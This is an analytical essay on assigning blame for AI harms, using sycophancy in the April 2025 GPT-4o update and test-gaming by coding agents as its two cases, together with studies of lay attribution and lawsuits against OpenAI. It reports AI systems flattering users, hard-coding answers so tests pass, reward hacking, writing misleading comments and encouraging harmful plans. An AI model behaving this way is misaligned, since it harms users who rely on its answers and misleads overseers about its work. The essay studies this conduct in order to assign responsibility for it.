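OpenAI's second argument is that evaluations will sometimes lag behind what developers learn from real use. This is fair for problems that nobody has thought of. It also has some force when applied to the severity of the harm, because OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and flattery is more dangerous in that setting. But OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy itself, since it had written a rule against it, and it had not tested whether its model followed that rule.

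Withholding a product can also harm people who depend on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on users who found GPT-4o hard to give up. That harm comes from taking away a model people already have, whereas holding back the April update would have left OpenAI's users with the version they were using. The argument against withholding is stronger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a delay would have kept a more capable model from every programmer over a fault that was rare in normal use.

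In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which an international report on AI safety had applied to malfunctions. He complains that the report left unclear whose intentions mattered. Ordinary users may be unable to spot a malfunction, but developers can foresee it once the risk is known, and Dobbe argues that they are then responsible for preventing it. Otherwise, users may take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

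Dobbe published this in February 2025, the same month Anthropic disclosed its model's special-casing and two months before the GPT-4o update. By then, researchers had described both failures, so neither company could reasonably call the kind of failure unforeseeable. OpenAI can still say that it did not foresee how strongly this update would flatter people, and Anthropic that it did not know how often its model would game tests when customers used it. Those claims concern the size of the harm, and they may reduce the blame.

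## Who is to blame on each answer?

Once we decide who intended the harm, we know whose conduct to examine and what they would need to have known to be at fault. That doesn't settle who is to blame, because a company can be at fault for a harm it never intended, and a system might intend a harm without being an appropriate target for blame.

The table applies the three answers to both cases, using the Model Penal Code's grades of fault.

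| Answer | Case | Who is to blame | Grade of fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system intended the harm | Sycophancy | The system, if it is a fit target for blame | Purpose, if it aimed to mislead | Weak: no experiment discussed here shows a model agreeing in order to keep a user mistaken |
| The system intended the harm | Test-gaming | The system, if it is a fit target for blame | Purpose for the fake, at most knowledge for the user's loss | Moderate: models mostly cheat more as games get harder, and some cheat despite a ban |
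| The reward determined the harm | Sycophancy | Whoever chose the signal and kept it | Negligence, or recklessness if they knew the risk | Good: some raters favour agreement, and training can amplify this |
| The reward determined the harm | Test-gaming | Whoever chose weak tests or let cheats into the training examples | Negligence, or recklessness if they knew the risk | Good: in a small experiment, removing the cheats kept gaming close to zero |
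| The developers foresaw the harm | Sycophancy | OpenAI, for the April 2025 update | Negligence before the launch | OpenAI's own account: it had not tested for a fault that its rules named |
| The developers foresaw the harm | Test-gaming | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Knowledge that some users would get fakes, with less blame for the precautions it took | Anthropic's own account: it found the fault, partly reduced it and disclosed it |

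### If the system intended the harm

A three-year-old breaks a cup and hides the pieces from her father. She intends to deceive him, but we don't blame her as we would an adult, because she barely understands why deceiving him is wrong. In criminal law, the Model Penal Code similarly excuses people whose mental illness leaves them without substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to obey the law, even if they intended what they did.

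Language models show some signs of both capacities. One of the small coding models could identify its tricks as reward hacks when researchers asked, and models playing games cheated less when their instructions forbade it. But a model can use the word "cheating" correctly without understanding why cheating matters, just as a driver who can't tell red from green can learn that the top light means stop. The coding model also described its own cheating as preventing reward hacking, so even its use of the word was unreliable.

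When we blame someone, we also usually expect them to explain what they did, apologise and make amends. A sycophantic chatbot will often apologise when challenged, whether or not it has done anything wrong, so we learn very little from its apology. A coding agent can't repay the hotel for its lost bookings. Its developers can retrain it, but that is more like repairing faulty brakes than holding a driver responsible.

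*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an English criminal case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could carry it out. If a person had said this, a court could well have convicted them as an accessory, since even a few words of encouragement can be enough. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law treats AI as software or property, which cannot have a guilty mind. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

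Current AI systems are therefore poor targets for blame, even when they have something like an intention. Krook also considers holding AI agents responsible for crimes, but finds this unsatisfying for practical reasons.

### The responsibility gap

If the system isn't a fit target for blame, there may be nobody else to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook summarises his argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer can't foresee or control, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for those actions. Society then has to choose between banning such machines and accepting some harms for which nobody is responsible.

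The argument is strongest when the failure is new. If the first developers to reward an agent for passing tests had found a list of three years in its code, they could fairly have said they had no reason to expect it. The argument is much weaker for sycophancy and test-gaming today, because developers know that both happen, even if they can't predict which user will receive a bad answer.

A dog owner is in a similar position. She can't predict which visitor her dog will bite, but if it has already bitten three people, she is at fault for leaving the gate open. The dog may well have meant to bite, but that doesn't excuse her. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the law takes the same approach, since someone injured by an animal sues its owner or keeper.

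A developer's fault likewise doesn't shrink if the system turns out to have intended the harm, because that fault depends on what the developer knew, should have known and could have done. In the earlier example, the salesman's lie doesn't make his manager any less careless for designing a commission scheme that rewarded lying.

Two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, because blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. If the hotel loses $10,000 and a court divides the loss, the shares have to add up to $10,000, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Confusing blame with compensation can make it seem that blaming one person more means blaming the other less.

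An agent's behaviour can reduce its developer's fault in one case, when the agent gets round a careful safeguard by a method that no expert had anticipated. The developer is then less to blame because of the care it took and what it could foresee, not because the agent had an aim.

A smaller gap remains when an agent writes a false comment to mislead a reviewer and its developers were merely negligent. Something like deliberate deception has taken place, but nobody who can be held responsible for it can be blamed for doing it on purpose. The reviewer may feel that a finding of negligence doesn't describe what happened to him. That is uncomfortable, but we already accept the same result when a small child lies or a dog attacks.

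### If the reward determined the harm

A reward signal can't be at fault, so the blame falls on the people who chose it and the people who kept it, who may have known different things. An engineer who first rewards passed tests may reasonably believe that the tests are a good measure of working code. A manager who later finds a list of three years among the rewarded programs has learned that they are not. The engineer may have been negligent at most, but the manager is reckless if they keep using the same tests without any other precaution.

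On this answer, the more predictable a reward's effect, the more the people who chose it are to blame, although the answer can sound like an excuse that makes the mathematics of training responsible. If these people could have calculated or measured that a signal would make a chatbot agree with false claims, they can hardly call the result an accident.

A reward often reflects many people's decisions, which makes blame hard to assign. Krook describes this as the problem of "many hands", in which a company does something harmful but no one person is clearly responsible. Suppose three teams each make a change that raises wrongful agreement by two percentage points, and company rules let a team launch any change that raises it by less than three. Each team has followed the rules, but together they have raised wrongful agreement by six points. Whoever was responsible for the combined product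 is at fault for not measuring the total increase. If nobody had that job, the company is at fault for not assigning it. The GPT-4o update resembled this example, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

People who never worked on the reward can share the blame. The numbers-game experiment showed what a few cheats among the training examples can do, so whoever prepares training examples for a commercial model should check them for cheats.

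### If the developers foresaw the harm

On the third answer, the grade of fault depends first on what the developers knew. But each employee of a company may know only part of what matters. If one tester recognises that an update flatters people but tells only her immediate colleague, and the executive who approves the launch hears nothing, it isn't obvious whether the company knew.

Mukherjee and Chang describe two ways courts already hold companies responsible. One makes a company liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and the other treats the intentions of senior officials as the company's own. The tester's knowledge matters more under the first rule. Morally, a company shouldn't be able to reduce its fault by making it hard for bad news to reach the people in charge.

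The second consideration is how much care the developers took. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is due if

*B* < *P* · *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose programmers use a coding agent in a million sessions. It special-cases in one session out of every 1,000, which makes 1,000 fakes, and one fake in 50 causes a loss of $5,000. The expected loss is 20 × $5,000, or $100,000. A check that halved the number of fakes would prevent $50,000 of losses, so a developer that refused to spend $40,000 on it would be negligent.

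The formula is only as good as its estimates. A company that has never measured how often its model flatters people can't calculate *P*, and some harms of sycophancy, such as a broken friendship, are hard to price.

### Users and raters

Raters deserve little blame on any of the three answers, because each rater makes only a few judgements and rarely means to reward flattery. Krook argues that when an AI agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime, their liability probably depends on what they knew. The same principle fits raters. A rater who deliberately rewarded false answers to sabotage a model would be seriously at fault, but one who found an agreeable answer kinder would not.

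Users differ more in how much they are to blame. The programmer who installed `february_days` in the hotel's booking system was a victim of the fake, but she also owed the hotel some care. Testing one more leap year would have taken her a minute. The hotel could reasonably blame her for skipping that test, and the developer for an agent that produces fakes. Her share of the blame would be larger if the developer had clearly warned her, and smaller if the agent had told her that it had implemented the calendar rule.

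It is harder to expect the same vigilance from someone who asks a chatbot for advice, because sycophancy affects the judgement they would need to notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, so telling users to look out for bad answers would not have helped much. A user who leaves out half the story of a quarrel is partly responsible for the advice she gets, but the friend she quarrelled with is not, and may still lose the friendship.

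### How lay people assign blame

These arguments are about who *should* get the blame, but jurors and customers may see things differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people assign blame. They asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user, Henry Brown. The versions differed in how much the AI decided for itself. In some, Brown ordered the hack. In others, he asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack the bank. In the rest, he only mentioned that he needed funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the method.

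Participants rated the blame of each party separately from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores.

| Story | Participants | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, first study | 50 | 78 | 45 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hack | 54 | 47 | 87 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, second study | 56 | 74 | 50 | Not mentioned |
| AI chooses the goal and the method | 52 | 73 | 49 | Not mentioned |
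| User orders the hack, and the developer had found the danger but released the AI anyway | 81 | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| User asks for money, and the developer had not tested the AI properly | 78 | 68 | 36 | 82 |

People blamed the AI heavily when it chose the criminal method, but they still blamed the developer, who received the highest score of the three in the last story. Mentioning the developer's failure lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, while the AI's score did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results show that people will blame a developer even when an AI acts on its own, but Matthias's argument is about whether such blame is fair.

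In another study, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank. The human scored 94 and the AI 26. An AI that chose to hack the bank had scored 74, so participants judged the decision less harshly when an AI made it. They may have doubted that an AI can be fully responsible, but the scores don't measure what they thought the AI understood.

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one (78 and 82, not a significant difference). This suggests that ordinary people might not blame Anthropic, which found its model's fault, more than OpenAI, which had not tested for one. But the two stories also differed in what the user asked for, and a malicious user may have drawn some attention away from the developer.

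The stories fit test-gaming better than sycophancy. A programmer who asks for working code and receives a fake resembles Brown, who asked for money and got a bank hack. But a bank hack is far more serious than a faulty function, and the stories stated that the AI had "decided, autonomously" to commit it, whereas in real cases of test-gaming, whether the AI decided this is disputed. Sycophancy fits less well because the harm often depends on what the user does after reading the answer, and the user may also be the victim. None of the stories included raters, and none of the developers in them had warned the public.

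People may also be too quick to see intention in a bad result. In Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, an adviser tells a company chairman that a new programme will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care and approves it purely for profit. Most people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, most said that he did not help it intentionally. In both stories the effect on the environment was a foreseen side effect, and the only difference was whether it was good or bad.

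Suppose a company adopts a new reward signal to raise its ratings, knowing that the signal will also change how often its chatbot corrects people. Knobe's finding suggests that many jurors would say the company changed this intentionally if corrections became rarer, but few would if they became more common. A juror who has read about a death would probably be even more inclined to call the harm intentional, so lawyers and judges need to ask separately what the company was aiming at and what it knew. Unlike Knobe's chairman, who said he didn't care about the harm, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy.

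### What people are suing over

Several lawsuits over ChatGPT now raise these issues. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and their lawyers later added an allegation of intentional misconduct. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

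In another suit, the alleged behavior is especially close to sycophancy as researchers define it. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that they allege GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from a drug that controlled her seizures, and that it at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026. *The New York Times* reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

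The Wan family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. They point to OpenAI's rules for its models, which, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains, treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit users can't override but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. This difference would be good evidence that a stricter medical rule was feasible, but not that it would have worked, since a model can break its developers' rules.

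State governments are suing as well. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as a 'public nuisance'* describes Florida's ten-count complaint of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to launch ahead of Google. It also accuses the company of knowingly releasing a dangerous product and suppressing internal warnings, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

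On 14 October 2026, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed vulnerable people to foreseeable harm. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) describes their argument that people come to trust a reassuring and highly agreeable chatbot, so its answers have more influence on them when they are vulnerable. OpenAI replies that it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them.

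These claims are still allegations. None of the reports discussed here, the latest from late November 2026, records a court finding that OpenAI was at fault. The only ruling they describe was procedural. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court. Florida then asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (FOX 13) reports that the request was awaiting a judge's decision, and *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times, October) mentions no ruling on it.

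### Which claims require intent

Most of these claims could succeed without proof that anyone intended the harm. The table simplifies what the main ones usually require, and the exact rules differ between states.

| Claim | What the company must have known or intended | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Usually nothing, if the product was unreasonably dangerous | Florida, Wan |
| Failure to warn | It knew or should have known of the danger | Florida, Raine |
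| Negligence | It should have foreseen the danger and taken more care | Florida, Wan |
| Gross negligence | Roughly, it consciously disregarded a serious danger | Florida |
| Deceiving consumers | Often no intention to deceive, depending on the statute | Iowa |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | It knew that a statement was false and intended people to rely on it | Florida |

Even the fraud claim doesn't require anyone to have intended the chatbot to flatter people. Florida would have to show that OpenAI intended people to rely on false statements about ChatGPT. A company could have done that even if the sycophancy was an unwanted side effect. It could also be liable for a defective design without having committed fraud.

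Public nuisance, another of Florida's claims, concerns harm to the community as a whole and doesn't always require intent. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta on such a claim, in addition to a $375 million penalty from a jury.

OpenAI's defences follow the same pattern. Several private suits concern an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, after which prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In one suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This argument responds to claims of negligence and failure to warn, and it concerns one man's plans, which are much harder to foresee than a general tendency to flatter.

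Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts accept this, claims of defective design could fail however dangerous the chatbot was, and plaintiffs would have to rely more on what OpenAI knew. The families and survivors have since amended their suits. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November 2026 in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

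The degree of fault would matter more in a criminal case. FOX 13 reports that Florida's attorney general has opened an investigation into possible criminal charges over the shooting. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor could not rely on a defective design alone and would usually have to prove at least recklessness or, for some offences, criminal negligence.

### Test-gamed code in court

None of these suits is about test-gamed code, though such a suit may exist. They are likely to be rarer because a fake function usually causes financial loss rather than death, and many American states don't let people use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses. The hotel would probably have to rely on its contract with whoever supplied the booking system, and that supplier on its contract with the AI company, which may limit what the AI company has to pay.

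The hotel would also struggle to prove what had happened, since an accidental bug could cause the same failure. A lawyer would need the code, and ideally a record of how the agent wrote it. But if special-cased software injured somebody, for instance by miscalculating a dose in a medical device, the injured person could bring much the same claims as the families suing OpenAI.

### Using a system's aims as evidence against people

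If an AI system can't be a defendant, its behaviour may still reveal something about the people who made it. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine three features of a system, each as a stand-in for something they would normally look for in a person:

- **Goal-directedness**, meaning what the system's behaviour is organised around, stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, meaning what the system can anticipate, stands in for foresight.
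- **Safety architecture**, meaning the safeguards around the system, stands in for the standard of care.

They would then draw a graph of how the developers, the companies that adapted or deployed the system, its users and any other AI systems contributed to the harm. They call this approach a "permeable legal fiction". A court would treat the system as if it were an agent long enough to trace the human choices behind its conduct, without making it a legal person.

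Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, the developer can say that the system has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the software. The system's independence therefore protects everyone from liability. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to set that independence aside and examine the decisions that made the copying likely.

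In the case of the special-cased `february_days`, a court might find that the agent was organised around passing tests, that it could recognise its list of years as a fake, and that nobody had installed a monitor to catch such lists. The court could then ask who chose the tests, who knew about earlier fakes, and who decided not to install a monitor.

The main difficulty is that a system's goal may differ from its developers'. Mukherjee and Chang justify their approach partly by pointing out that developers optimise these systems for reward signals aligned with human decisions. But the CoinRun agent earned its reward only for reaching the coin and still learned to run to the right. A court that inferred the researchers' intent from the agent's behaviour would wrongly conclude that they had wanted it to ignore coins. Similarly, a company may write a rule against flattery and still produce a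 chatbot that tries to please everyone.

A system's foresight is an unreliable guide to its developers' blame. A coding agent may be able to tell that its program will fail in 2028 even though nobody at the company has seen the program. What the agent could predict would count against its developers only if they had, or should have had, some way of finding it out.

Safeguards are better evidence, because people decide whether to build them. A persistent fault can also be evidence of negligence. If a simple test would have exposed it, the developers either ran the test and knew, or failed to run it when they should have. A court would need the company's test results, internal warnings and records of who approved the launch to find out which.
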